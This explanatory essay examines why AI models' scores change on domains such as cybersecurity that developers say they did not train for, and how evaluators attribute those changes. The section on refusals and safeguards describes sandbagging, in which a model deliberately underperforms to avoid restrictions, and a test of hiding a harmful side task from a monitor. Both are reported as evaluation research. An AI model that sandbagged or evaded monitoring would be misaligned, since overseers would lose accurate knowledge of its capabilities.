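# How AI model capabilities change on domains not targeted in training, and how such changes are attributed

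## What does it mean for a domain to be untargeted?

Companies that build large language models (AI systems that learn from text and can write, program and operate software) train each new model on some tasks and test it on many others. Scores often change on subjects the company says it did not train for, and it is usually hard to know why. Computer security is the main case at present, because a model that can find the flaws in a program can help people repair them or break in. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the security skills of Anthropic's model emerged from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. OpenAI, by contrast, presented its coding model in *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) as the first it had directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities.

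A domain is a group of related tasks on which testers score a model, such as computer security, biology, or mathematics. Calling a domain untargeted means claiming that the developer did not train the model for it. A developer can train for a domain in several ways, so this claim may be true for some of them and false for others.

### How a skill gets into a model

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model learns to predict what comes next in a vast collection of text, much of it from the public web. Developers don't choose most of this text for a particular purpose. The collection is broad enough to include proofs, recipes, gene sequences and hackers' write-ups of old break-ins, and a model that gets better at predicting the write-ups learns some of what their writers knew.

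Everything after that is called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer gives the model example answers to imitate. These datasets are far smaller, and someone has chosen their contents, so they are better evidence of what the developer wanted. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts tasks whose answers a program can check, and each success makes the steps that led to it more likely. This method suits maths problems with known answers and code that can be tested.

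Security skill is also easy to reward in training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the document that reports on the model's testing, capabilities and safeguards, describes a test built on an old version of the Firefox browser. The model gets a collection of crashes and has to turn one of them into an exploit (a working attack) that copies a secret to another directory. It passes or fails depending on whether the secret is copied. Anthropic uses this as a test, but a task of the same form would work just as well for training.

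Along the way the developer saves copies of the model (checkpoints, or snapshots) and can score each of them.

### Four senses of "targeted"

A developer can aim training at a domain in at least these senses:

1. Goal: it set out to raise the model's scores on the domain.
2. Tasks: it used tasks from the domain in training.
3. Data: it left material about the domain in the training data, or added some.
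4. Selection: it chose between checkpoints partly by their scores on the domain.

Sometimes a domain is both a goal of training and the source of the training tasks. OpenAI's November 2026 announcement, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, introduced a model trained to find and validate exploitable vulnerabilities. Finding and validating vulnerabilities was therefore the goal, and the training tasks almost certainly involved it too.

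GPT-5.5-Cyber is harder to classify. OpenAI wrote that it did not intend the first preview of this model to be much more capable at security than the ordinary GPT-5.5, and that the training mainly made it more permissive with security requests. The Hacker News (2026) reported a test in which GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3% of the requests and GPT-5.6 Sol, a later general-purpose model, completed 1.5%, presumably because it declined the rest. It is hard to see how a developer could train a model to be this permissive without using security tasks. So OpenAI almost certainly targeted security in the sense that it trained on security tasks, although greater skill was not the goal.

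A developer can also aim to improve a domain without training on any of its tasks. For example, a developer that wants a model to be better at security might train it more on programming and hope that its security skills improve too.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 states that the company did not optimise the model for security and "did not deliberately train Sonnet 5 on cybersecurity tasks". This covers both the goal of training and the tasks used, but the word "deliberately" leaves room for incidental training on security. Any large set of programming exercises will include some where the bug to fix is a security hole, and a developer that never filtered those out could truthfully write the same sentence.

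Anthropic lists its training data sources as public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, all after cleaning and filtering. That description neither includes nor excludes writing about security, but some is very likely in the data, given how much of it is on the public web. Leaving such material in is weak evidence that a developer targeted security, because by that standard it targeted every subject people write about except those it filtered out. Adding material, for example by buying a collection of vulnerability reports, is stronger evidence because a developer usually has a reason for doing so.

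Anthropic scores multiple snapshots during training to judge risk. For biology, it ran its automated tests on several snapshots and reported the highest score on each test as an estimate of the most the model can do. Neither practice is selection in the sense above, which requires releasing a snapshot because of its score. Selecting a snapshot that way could have a noticeable effect. Suppose ten snapshots are equally good on average, and their scores are normally distributed around that average with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of the ten will score, on average, about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, a gain of about 4.6 points without any additional training.

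It can also be unclear where a domain ends. According to Microsoft's *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash Model Card*, the company trained the model for defensive tasks such as patching bugs and not for offensive ones such as deploying malware. Microsoft therefore targeted only part of computer security, but training on one part may also improve the other. Carlini and colleagues observe that the improvements that made Mythos Preview much better at patching vulnerabilities also made it much better at exploiting them. If that holds for other models, a developer that trains only on defensive tasks can improve a model's offensive ability without aiming to. Claims about untargeted domains are therefore easier to assess when the developer names the tasks it means, and "we didn't train on cyber" is close to useless without that detail.

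Sometimes a developer doesn't say whether it trained a model for a domain. Anthropic begins the security chapters for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 by denying that it trained the models for security. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model under two levels of safeguards, begins the same chapter with the company's strongest security results up to then. The chapter's introduction doesn't say whether the model was trained for security. This omission leaves the domain's status unknown and isn't an admission that security was targeted.

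### Rises and falls, intended and not

A score can go down as well as up, and a developer may want either. That gives four cases:

| | The score rises | The score falls |
|---|---|---|
| **Incidental** (training aimed at something else) | Incidental rise: a man takes up rowing and finds that he can carry a heavy suitcase upstairs. | Incidental fall: a woman moves to Spain, speaks Spanish every day, and her school French gets rusty. |
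| **Deliberate** (the developer set out to produce it) | Deliberate rise: a learner driver practises parallel parking every evening and gets better at it. | Deliberate reduction: a bank stops teaching new clerks how to open the vault, so that they can't. |

All four have at least one candidate example among recent models. On the Firefox test, Anthropic counted 22 working exploits in 250 attempts for Claude Opus 4.8 and 131 for its successor, Opus 5. Anthropic says it did not deliberately train Opus 5 on security tasks, so this would be a large incidental rise.

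A single OpenAI model may show both a deliberate gain in capability and an incidental loss. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* that it had trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to do better at exploit development and advanced security research. The model beat GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests turning known vulnerabilities into working attacks. But The Hacker News reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber does worse than Sol on some open-ended work, which OpenAI presumably did not want.

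Developers sometimes try to reduce a capability deliberately. Anthropic wrote that while training Claude Opus 4.7 it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's security capabilities, meaning to lower them while preserving the others. This shows that Anthropic made the attempt, but not whether a developer can lower one skill without affecting related ones.

### Attribution

In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic denies that it trained for security and says that whatever security skill the model shows "likely comes from general improvements in capability". This is a hedged attribution. An attribution is a claim about which part of a model's training caused a change in what it can do. We can make such a claim precise by treating it as the answer to a counterfactual question: what would the score have been if one ingredient of the training had been absent and everything else had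 stayed the same?

Write S(all) for the score of the finished model, and S(all without x) for the score of a model with the same training minus ingredient x. Then

effect of x = S(all) − S(all without x).

The improvement from one model to the next is a different quantity. Opus 5 produced 109 more exploits than Opus 4.8, and that figure reflects everything that changed between the two models, including data, tasks, methods and perhaps size. To isolate the effect of one ingredient, researchers have to train a second model without it and compare the two, which is called an ablation. At full scale, this means paying for a large training run to produce a model that nobody wants to sell, which probably explains why attributions are usually made without an ablation.

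Even a developer with unlimited money who trains a model without the security tasks has to choose between stopping training earlier and filling the gap with other tasks. The security score may hardly drop if the developer adds more programming, but it could drop much more if the developer adds translation exercises. Both are legitimate versions of "without the security tasks", so anyone who makes an attribution ought to specify which they mean.

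Ingredients can also strengthen each other's effects. For example, a model might score 40 with neither extra programming practice nor security tasks, 45 with the programming alone, 44 with the security tasks alone, and 60 with both. Leaving the security tasks out of the full training would lower the score by 15 points, and leaving out the programming instead would lower it by 16. These effects add up to 31 points, but the total rise is only 20. There is therefore no single correct figure for the share of the rise that came from security training, even though we know the model would have scored 45 without it.

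A domain's scores can also improve for reasons other than the training that targeted it. A developer might train a model heavily on security and credit that training for a rise in its security score that general progress would have produced anyway.

### One rise, four histories

Suppose a developer's last model scored 40 out of 100 on a security test, and its new model scores 60 on the same test under the same conditions. At least four histories could explain the two scores an outsider sees, and they lead to quite different expectations about the next model.

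Perhaps the developer trained the model for much longer on programming and multi-step reasoning and used no security tasks. Without the extra training, the model would have scored about 41. In that case, the next model will probably score higher again even if the developer avoids security tasks, because developers will keep improving their models at programming. The developer should test security capabilities on every release, including those it considers unrelated to security.

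Suppose instead that the developer added three thousand break-in exercises to the reinforcement learning, and that the model would have scored 42 without them. The developer can probably raise the next model's score by using more exercises. Dropping them would return the score to the low forties if the next model is trained from scratch, but if it is built on this one, much of the skill will likely carry over. The gain may also be narrow, so a security test that looks nothing like the exercises could show a much smaller rise.

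A third possibility is that a new web crawl added a huge archive of vulnerability reports to the training data without anyone noticing. Without the archive, the score would have been 43. The next model will keep the skill as long as the archive stays in the data, but training on the same reports again won't add another 17 points. A filter could remove the skill if the developer knew what to filter. In this case, the developer could truthfully say that it never set out to train for security, and wrongly conclude that the skill must have come from general progress.

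Finally, the developer may have picked a lucky checkpoint. Selection alone would rarely add 20 points, but suppose the score varied between 38 and 60 during training, and the developer released the checkpoint that scored 60 because of that score, when an ordinary one would have scored 42. Nothing about the training improved, so the next model should score in the low forties unless the developer picks its checkpoint the same way. Some of the 60 was probably also luck in one round of testing, and that part would disappear if the developer retested the same checkpoint on fresh questions.

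## Did the capability change, or only the score?

A model's score can rise without any change in its capability. The developer may have released a checkpoint that scored well by chance, the test questions may have leaked into the training data, the new model may have been tested with more compute or better tools, or a safety filter may have blocked the old model more often. An evaluator has to rule out these explanations before asking which part of the training caused the change.

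### Contamination

Contamination occurs when the training data includes test questions or answers. The model can then recall an answer instead of working it out, so its score rises on that test and hardly anywhere else. This usually happens by accident, when a developer's web crawl picks up the same public pages that the benchmark's problems came from.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A model reads each report and the project's code and writes a fix, which hidden tests then check. OpenAI created this version in 2024, and it became a standard measure of coding skill, but OpenAI dropped it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests were faulty.

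The first sign of a leak was that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests require a parameter, "edit_only", that the bug report doesn't ask for. The model's reasoning mentioned this parameter and roughly which version of the software had added it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem's wording for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's ID number to produce the fix, down to the correct lines of the file.

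OpenAI also asked software engineers to audit 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. Often the tests required details that the bug report left out, such as the name of a new function, so they rejected working fixes. Such tests give contaminated models a larger advantage, because a model trained on the original fix can reproduce the missing details.

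The audit found about 82 faulty tasks, so a model that solved all the others and none of these would score 83.6%. Three months later Anthropic reported 88.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, so the model passed at least 25 of the faulty tasks in an average run. It may have done so by guessing the missing details, following the projects' usual conventions, or reproducing memorised fixes. Anthropic does screen its results for memorisation, but I read very little into the one-point gain over Opus 4.7 on this test. On SWE-bench Pro, the harder benchmark that OpenAI now recommends, the gain was 4.9 points.

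The best protection against contamination is to use questions the model can't have seen. Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which took place after the company had collected almost all the training data. For biology, Anthropic used genetic sequences that its partner, Dyno Therapeutics, had never published. A model with web access can also look up answers during a test, so Anthropic blocks sites known to discuss Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. Another model then reads the transcripts, and Anthropic marks an answer wrong if it is confirmed to have come from such a site. An outsider can do a rougher check by comparing scores on an old and a new test of the same skill, since contamination should raise only the old test's score.

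### Tools, budgets and attempts

Elicitation means the prompts, tools, computing budget and number of attempts that testers use to bring out what a model can do. Its effects can be as large as the difference between two models. Opus 4.8 answered 49.8% of Humanity's Last Exam correctly without tools and 57.9% with web search and the ability to run code. On a test of rebuilding whole programs from scratch, the model's score rose from 79% to 88% as Anthropic increased the budget from one million tokens (short chunks of text) to five million.

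The number of attempts affects the score even more. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a task each time it tries. If the tester allows five independent attempts and counts the task as solved when any of them works, the model has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of getting credit for the task.

Some changes in elicitation are easy to miss. After Opus 4.7's release, its score on a computer-use test changed because Anthropic fixed a bug in the zoom tool and let the model write more per turn. The research organisation Epoch AI notes on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that it significantly upgraded its scaffold in February 2026. A scaffold is the software that gives a model its tools and runs it through a task, so scores from before and after the upgrade aren't directly comparable.

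Scores can also fall without a loss of capability. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.79 on a long virology task on which Opus 4.7 had scored 0.82. Outside databases limited the model's requests, which made three subtasks impossible. Its answers also skipped small steps that the marking scheme rewards. Anthropic didn't regard the lower score as evidence of a true regression. That seems right for the limited requests but is less clear for the skipped steps, because a model may leave out a step that it doesn't know.

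The obvious way to tell is to rerun the old model under the new conditions, as Anthropic did for a web-research test after changing its setup. Another is to keep the conditions fixed for years. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, does this for its shorter security tasks. According to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI allows every model 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare models over time.

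AISI acknowledges that scores under this cap understate what models can do. In its simulated attacks on company networks, it allows up to 100 million tokens and thinks even more would help. Recent models gain the most from larger budgets, so the cap probably also hides some of the progress between models. It would be better to publish each model's score at several budgets, to show whether a new model scores higher at all of them or only at the larger ones.

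### Refusals, safeguards and holding back

A model that declines a task fails it, however capable it is. The model itself may refuse, or a separate safety classifier may block the exchange. Anthropic tested Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 with and without such safeguards on CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 tasks in which the model has to reproduce a known software vulnerability from a description:

| Share of vulnerabilities reproduced | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
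|---|---|---|
| Safeguards off | 73.1% | 78.8% |
| Safeguards on | 7.1% | 1.0% |

The newer model, Opus 4.8, improved at security, although someone who saw only the bottom row would think it had lost most of its skill. On the Firefox test, both models scored zero with safeguards on. With safeguards off, Opus 4.8 produced a working exploit in 8.8% of attempts and Opus 4.7 in 1.2%. Anthropic says that Opus 4.8 is somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most security tests without safeguards, and that the two are comparable with safeguards on. The safeguards are meant to lower performance, so scores with them on mainly measure the safeguards.

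To measure the skill, a developer can switch off the classifiers and test a "helpful-only" version of the model, which hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. The developer can also read the transcripts and count refusals separately from failed attempts. Outside testers often have access only to the released product, so a fall in the scores they report may just mean that the classifiers got stricter.

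A model might also fail on purpose while appearing to try, which researchers call sandbagging. It could do this to avoid the restrictions that a high score on a dangerous skill would bring. Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview read 780 transcripts from Opus 4.8's dangerous-capability tests and rate each for signs of sandbagging. A researcher then read the five that scored above a threshold. In four, Opus 4.8 was weighing conflicting demands in a DNA-design task, and the fifth contained a burst of gibberish. Anthropic found no clear sandbagging. This is decent evidence against obvious sandbagging, but a model that held back without mentioning it in its reasoning could have passed this check.

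Another check is to fine-tune the model briefly on successful attempts. Brief training can't teach much, so if the score rises sharply, the model probably had the skill already. Anthropic did something similar when it tested whether Opus 4.8 could complete a harmful side task while hiding it from a monitor. It trained the model on successful attempts from a different set of tasks. Without extended reasoning, the model's completion rate on the side task then rose from 15% to 41%, but the rate of completing it undetected barely changed, from 4.0% to 4.7%. Anthropic concluded that the training had mostly made the model more willing. Opus 4.8 had often refused these tasks openly, so this wasn't sandbagging, but the same method could expose a model that was hiding a skill.

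### Which checkpoint, and which grader?

Anthropic reports the highest biology score from several snapshots of a model, which for Sonnet 5 included a helpful-only version. This makes sense for judging risk, where the worst mistake is to underestimate the model. But the scores are a poor basis for comparing models, because a model's scores may come from different snapshots, so no single snapshot necessarily achieves all of them.

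The number of snapshots tested also affects the reported score. In the earlier example, picking the best of ten equally good snapshots added about 4.6 points by luck. Picking the best of two would add about 1.7, so a developer that tests ten snapshots of the new model and two of the old one will report a rise of about 3 points between two equally good models. Publishing every snapshot's score would solve this, as would retesting the chosen one. A later checkpoint can also actually be better, and AISI found stronger security results from a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview.

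Changes in grading can move scores much further. When answers are long, testers often have another model, the judge, mark them. On DRACO, a benchmark of research reports, Anthropic used a different judge because the original was no longer available. The DRACO paper reports that the choice of judge can shift scores by 10 to 25 points, although it doesn't change the ranking of the systems. So it's fine to compare two models marked by the same judge, but a comparison across judges could easily show a large gain even if capability hadn't changed. An evaluator who has kept the old model's answers can check for this without rerunning the model, by having the new judge mark those answers.

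### Saturation

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that the scores no longer distinguish them. A model's ability can then grow without its score rising. Anthropic dropped Cybench, a set of security challenges, from its tests of Opus 4.8 because the benchmark was saturated.

AISI has a similar problem. It estimates how long a task can be, measured by the time human experts need, before a model's success rate drops below 80%. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them. Because these models hardly ever failed, AISI couldn't tell how much longer tasks would have to be before success fell below 80%. Without its token cap, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate this length at all.

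Saturation can also make it look as if training favoured one domain over another. Suppose a new model's maths score goes from 96% to 98% while its security score goes from 50% to 65%. The rise in security looks far bigger, but the model has halved its errors in maths and cut its errors in security by only 30%. Harder tasks would show whether the maths gain is really the smaller one. Reading the remaining failures also helps, because if some questions are faulty, the real maximum is below 100%.

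### Chance

Suppose a model solves 24 of 40 security tasks and its successor solves 28, so the score rises from 60% to 70%. The standard error of a score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of tasks solved and n is the number of tasks. This is 7.7 percentage points for the old model and 7.2 for the new one. The standard error of the difference is √(7.7² + 7.2²), or about 11 points, which is more than the 10-point rise. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 11 points to a rise of 31. If the two models were equally good, the second would still beat the first by four or more tasks about one time in five.

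This calculation treats the two scores as if they came from different sets of tasks. If both models attempted the same 40 tasks, the evaluator can compare them task by task. Tasks that both models solve or both fail cancel out, which removes much of the noise from differences in task difficulty. Suppose the new model solved six tasks that the old one failed, and failed two that the old one solved. The results then differ on 8 of the 40 tasks, the new model scores 10 points higher, and the standard error of that difference is √((8/40 − 0.1²)/40), or 6.9 points.

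Rerunning both models sharpens the comparison further. A model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so some of those eight differences are luck. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this prediction noise from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. If each model attempts every task K times,

(standard error)² = (data variance + prediction variance / K) / n.

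In the example, the two variances add up to 0.19. If 0.05 of that is data variance and 0.14 is prediction variance, running each task ten times reduces the standard error to 4 points. A 10-point rise that held up across those runs would be hard to attribute to chance.

The benefit on real tests can be just as large. Wang considers two models that each solve about half of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. An unpaired comparison can detect a difference as small as about 11 points, a paired one 8 points, and a paired one with averaged reruns 2 to 4. Only adding tasks, not rerunning them, reduces data noise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends that developers publish paired differences and their standard errors. When developers publish only totals, readers are limited to the unpaired comparison.

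Repeated attempts can also make a result look more certain than it is. On the Firefox test, Sonnet 5 got partial credit in 33 of 250 attempts and Sonnet 4.6 in 22. Anthropic describes this as a slightly stronger performance, but the rise could easily be luck. If the attempts were independent, the rise of 4.4 percentage points would have a standard error of 2.8 points. But the 250 attempts are five tries at each of 50 kinds of crash, and tries at the same crash will tend to succeed or fail together. In the worst case, five tries give no more information than one, and the standard error grows by a factor of √5 to 6.2 points.

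However, sampling luck can't explain the jump from 22 working exploits with Opus 4.8 to 131 with Opus 5. The rise is 44 points, and the standard error is at worst about 8 points.

Evaluators often underestimate this kind of error. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, reports that standard errors that allow for repeated sampling can be more than three times the usual ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small, which would make the true errors 1.7 to 2.5 times the reported ones.

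### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have already argued at length about whether sudden rises are real. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. For example, models with 6 billion, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) got 1%, 8% and 80% of three-digit additions right, according to results recounted in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025).

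*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the metric often creates the apparent jump in ability. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if every token is correct. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, its score is p¹⁰. As p rises from 0.7 to 0.8 to 0.9, the score goes from 3% to 11% to 35%. The paper found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two all-or-nothing metrics. When arithmetic answers received partial credit, the improvement looked smooth.

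The same effect could arise in security, where an exploit works only if every step works. Between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, the share of attempts on the Firefox test that produced a working exploit rose about sevenfold, while the share that earned at least partial credit only doubled. The model improved on both measures, but how large the improvement looks depends on which one the developer reports.

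Later work found that the choice of metric explains some of the jumps but not others. Berti and colleagues report that Du and colleagues still saw jumps in experiments using metrics that give credit for degrees of confidence, and that Sun and Wang analyzed several thousand models and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation that fits both results. They randomly reset the final layers of a half-billion-parameter language model 80 times and retrained each copy on the same mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up a tenth of the mixture, the copies split into two groups. One scored near zero because it hadn't learned to answer in the right format, and the other did at least as well as guessing. The split remained under a continuous metric, so all-or-nothing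 scoring hadn't created it. In a separate experiment on addition, the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually with model size, even where the typical result jumped.

These were small models, and nobody has published a similar experiment at the scale of Opus 5, which would require training a frontier model dozens of times. But if large models vary in the same way, a new model could gain or lose a skill because of its random starting point. Retesting would confirm that the capability had changed, but the change would not have been caused by the training data or methods.

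## Why does training on one kind of task raise scores on another?

Training aimed at other domains is one of the remaining explanations for a higher score once an evaluator has ruled out leaked questions, changed test conditions and luck. Researchers call this effect transfer. It can happen because two domains need some of the same skills, or because training in one domain brings out knowledge that the model already had from pretraining. A skill learned in one domain can also let a model succeed at new tasks just often enough for training on them to start working. However, a better pretrained model can raise scores almost everywhere, which looks like transfer to an outside evaluator.

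### Shared skills

To turn a browser crash into a working attack, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out what the crash corrupts, write a script, run it, interpret the error and try again, perhaps for hours. Most of this is ordinary programming, and only a few steps need knowledge specific to attacks, such as how to get from corrupted memory to control of the program.

Getting better at ordinary programming can make a model much more likely to complete a security task. Suppose an exploit takes six ordinary programming steps and two security-specific steps, all of which have to work. A model that gets each programming step right 80% of the time and each security step right 70% of the time will succeed in 13% of attempts (0.8⁶ × 0.7²). If more programming practice raises the 80% to 95%, the success rate rises to 36%, although the model is no better at the security steps. Even perfect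 programming would raise it only to 49%.

Researchers can check whether general working habits transfer by training a model on tasks that have little to do with the test. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) did this in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, using Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open model from Alibaba with 122 billion parameters. They trained it on 363 office tasks, such as work with spreadsheets, calendars and web research, none of which involved software engineering. The model's score on SWE-Bench Pro still rose from 20.5% to 26.3%.

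That benchmark has 731 tasks, and the trained model solved 77 that the original had failed. The net gain was about 42 tasks, so the trained model must also have failed about 35 that the original had solved. The paired formula gives a standard error of about 1.4 points, so a lucky set of test tasks can't explain a gain of 5.8 points.

The trained model also worked differently. It ran formal tests in 73% of its attempts, up from 38%. It reread less material it had already seen, and its fixes added an average of 112 lines of code, compared with 416 for the original model. In one office task, the original model extracted 44 books from a library catalogue without checking whether it had read the whole file, whereas the trained model compared two views of the data first. In one software task, the original model replaced some old functions without looking for code that still called them, whereas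 the trained model found and updated that code. Both tasks required the habit of checking that the work was complete. However, Ritchie and colleagues picked their examples from tasks that the trained model newly solved, so the examples can't show how often this habit determined whether the model succeeded.

It is less clear that the office tasks themselves caused the gains. Before the reinforcement learning, the model was trained to imitate 3,000 successful attempts at the office tasks by Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and it may have picked up some of its better habits from Kimi. A companion paper, *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026), acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effects of the two stages. It also lists command-line terminals, which software engineers use constantly, among the tools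 in the office tasks. All the results come from one training run, with no comparison run trained on an equal amount of software engineering.

A narrower experiment points the same way. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on code repair alone, without tools or a working environment, also made models better at larger software tasks that combine code repair with navigating a project and running commands.

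How similar two tasks look is a poor guide to whether training on one will help with the other. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues at Meta (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one of four simulated environments at a time and tested it on the other three. The model did better in a simulated science laboratory after training on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, than after training on a simulated household. Yet the household tasks look far more like the laboratory ones, since both involve picking things up and using them.

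Across the four environments, transfer correlated with how much information the model had to process at each step and how much planning a task required. Four environments are too few for a correlation to mean much, but the researchers also added irrelevant details to the training tasks without changing the tasks themselves. The model then did better in environments it hadn't trained on, presumably because it got more practice at picking out what mattered. These factors don't guarantee improvement, and in the team's early runs scores on the untrained environments tended to fall.

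### Knowledge that the model already had

A pretrained model learns to continue text of every quality, including good and bad solutions to many problems, so it may be able to produce a correct proof but do so only occasionally. Reinforcement learning can then raise its score without teaching it any new mathematics, perhaps just by making it write out its intermediate steps or check them more often. The same parameters produce its answers in every domain, so these habits can also appear on tasks far from the problems used in training.

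To test whether a model could already solve problems before training, researchers give the original model many attempts at each one. Suppose it solves a problem on 5% of attempts and the trained model solves it on 60%. With 64 attempts, the original model has a 96% chance of solving it at least once. If the trained model's advantage disappears when both models get many attempts, the training mostly made existing solutions more frequent.

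Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, ran this comparison on the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. On problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the untrained 7-billion model caught up with the trained one at 64 attempts, but the untrained 32-billion model never did. On zebra puzzles, which involve combining clues to work out who lives where and owns what, both models could solve more after training, even when allowed many attempts. So bringing out knowledge the models already had explains some gains but not others. The results also depend on how much randomness the tester allows in the answers, and Cheng and colleagues advise treating them with caution.

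Maths scores can rise even when the training contains no maths. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared reinforcement learning on maths problems with reinforcement learning on ordinary chat prompts, where another model scored the answers. The chat training raised maths and coding scores nearly as much as the maths training did. Chat seems unlikely to teach a model to solve equations, so the model probably had the ability already. Rewarding only checkable answers did much less for open-ended writing.

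Cheng and colleagues also describe experiments by Shao and colleagues in which random or even incorrect rewards raised maths scores. The gains were often large for Qwen models and much smaller for other families. Because Qwen models are popular in this research, some of the transfer reported in papers may be due to how much mathematics Alibaba included in their pretraining.

### Training on one domain at a time

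The most direct way to measure transfer between domains is to train copies of one model on different domains and test every copy on all of them. Cheng and colleagues did this for six domains: mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, simulation (predicting a program's output without running it) and questions about tables. They trained each copy on 3,000 problems from one domain, and an additional copy on all 18,000. They did this at two model sizes and scored the copies on 13 tests.

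Maths, programming and science scores rose after training on other domains. Logic, simulation and table scores rose mainly after training on those domains themselves. The pattern was very similar at both model sizes. Training on the full mixture matched or beat training on the target domain alone, although the model trained on the mixture had six times as many problems to learn from.

A model trained to do well at maths can still do badly on logic puzzles. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 32-billion-parameter model trained mostly on maths, scored 89.8 on the MATH500 test but 0.5 on zebra puzzles. A model of the same size that Cheng and colleagues trained on all six domains, including logic, scored 86.0 on MATH500 and 45.2 on the puzzles.

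Their explanation is that pretraining data contains huge amounts of maths, code and science, so almost any reasoning practice can bring out those abilities, whereas the model has seen few zebra puzzles and has to learn them. This is plausible but remains a hypothesis, since a direct test would require Alibaba's pretraining data. Difficulty could also explain much of the pattern. Within maths and programming, training on other domains readily raised scores on the easier tests but raised them much less on the hardest ones. The models also scored close to zero on some of the logic and simulation tests. Unfamiliar tasks are often hard, and this experiment can't separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of difficulty.

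The difficulty of the training problems also matters. When the team trained the 7-billion-parameter model only on harder maths problems, it scored 5.9 points higher on AIME and 9.2 points lower on HumanEval, an easy programming test, than when they trained it on the full range. A developer could therefore change how much maths training improves programming scores just by changing which maths problems it uses.

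*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in the same month. It first used 16 benchmarks to compare 18 released models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. On average, scores rose by 2.9 points in the domains the developers had trained on and fell by 3.2 points in other domains.

The individual results behind those averages vary widely. Released models trained only on code gained an average of 9.5 points on programming and 15.4 on maths. But of the five such models, two from one project gained 30 and 25 points on programming, while the other three lost about a point on average. The developers also used different data, methods and starting models, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the training domain.

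The team's own training runs are better evidence. They trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, one on maths, one on programming and one on knowledge-heavy questions, with 40,000 problems each. Maths training raised programming scores, and programming training raised maths scores by less. Both lowered scores in law, medicine and finance. The copy trained on knowledge-heavy questions got worse at them but improved at maths. To explain the maths gain, Hu and colleagues suggest that loosely structured reasoning includes the structured kind. A simpler explanation may be that almost any training can easily bring out maths ability, as happened in the chat experiment.

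### Why the two studies differ

The studies agree fairly well about maths and programming. They differ mostly in what else they tested and where they started:

| | Cheng and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Straight from pretraining, 7 and 32 billion parameters | Already trained on long reasoning, 1.5 billion parameters |
| Problems per domain | 3,000 | 40,000 |
| Tests outside maths and programming | Science, logic, simulation, tables | Law, medicine, finance, fact-checking |
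| Version scored | The one with the best average across all tests | The one at the end of training |

The choice of tests probably matters most. Practice at algebra can teach a model to check its work, but not which drugs interact. This is also a problem for the exposure explanation, because the web contains plenty of medicine and law. Exposure may be necessary but not sufficient. A domain seems most likely to gain from unrelated training when the model already has the relevant knowledge and the task mainly requires reasoning with it.

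The starting model matters too. A model straight from pretraining hasn't learned to reason at length or to put its answer where the marking program looks for it. Training on any domain can teach it both, and scores then rise in every domain. Cheng and colleagues tried to limit this effect by training until scores levelled off, and by repeating the experiment on the larger model, which follows instructions better. Hu and colleagues used a model that had already learned most of this, so it had less room for general improvement.

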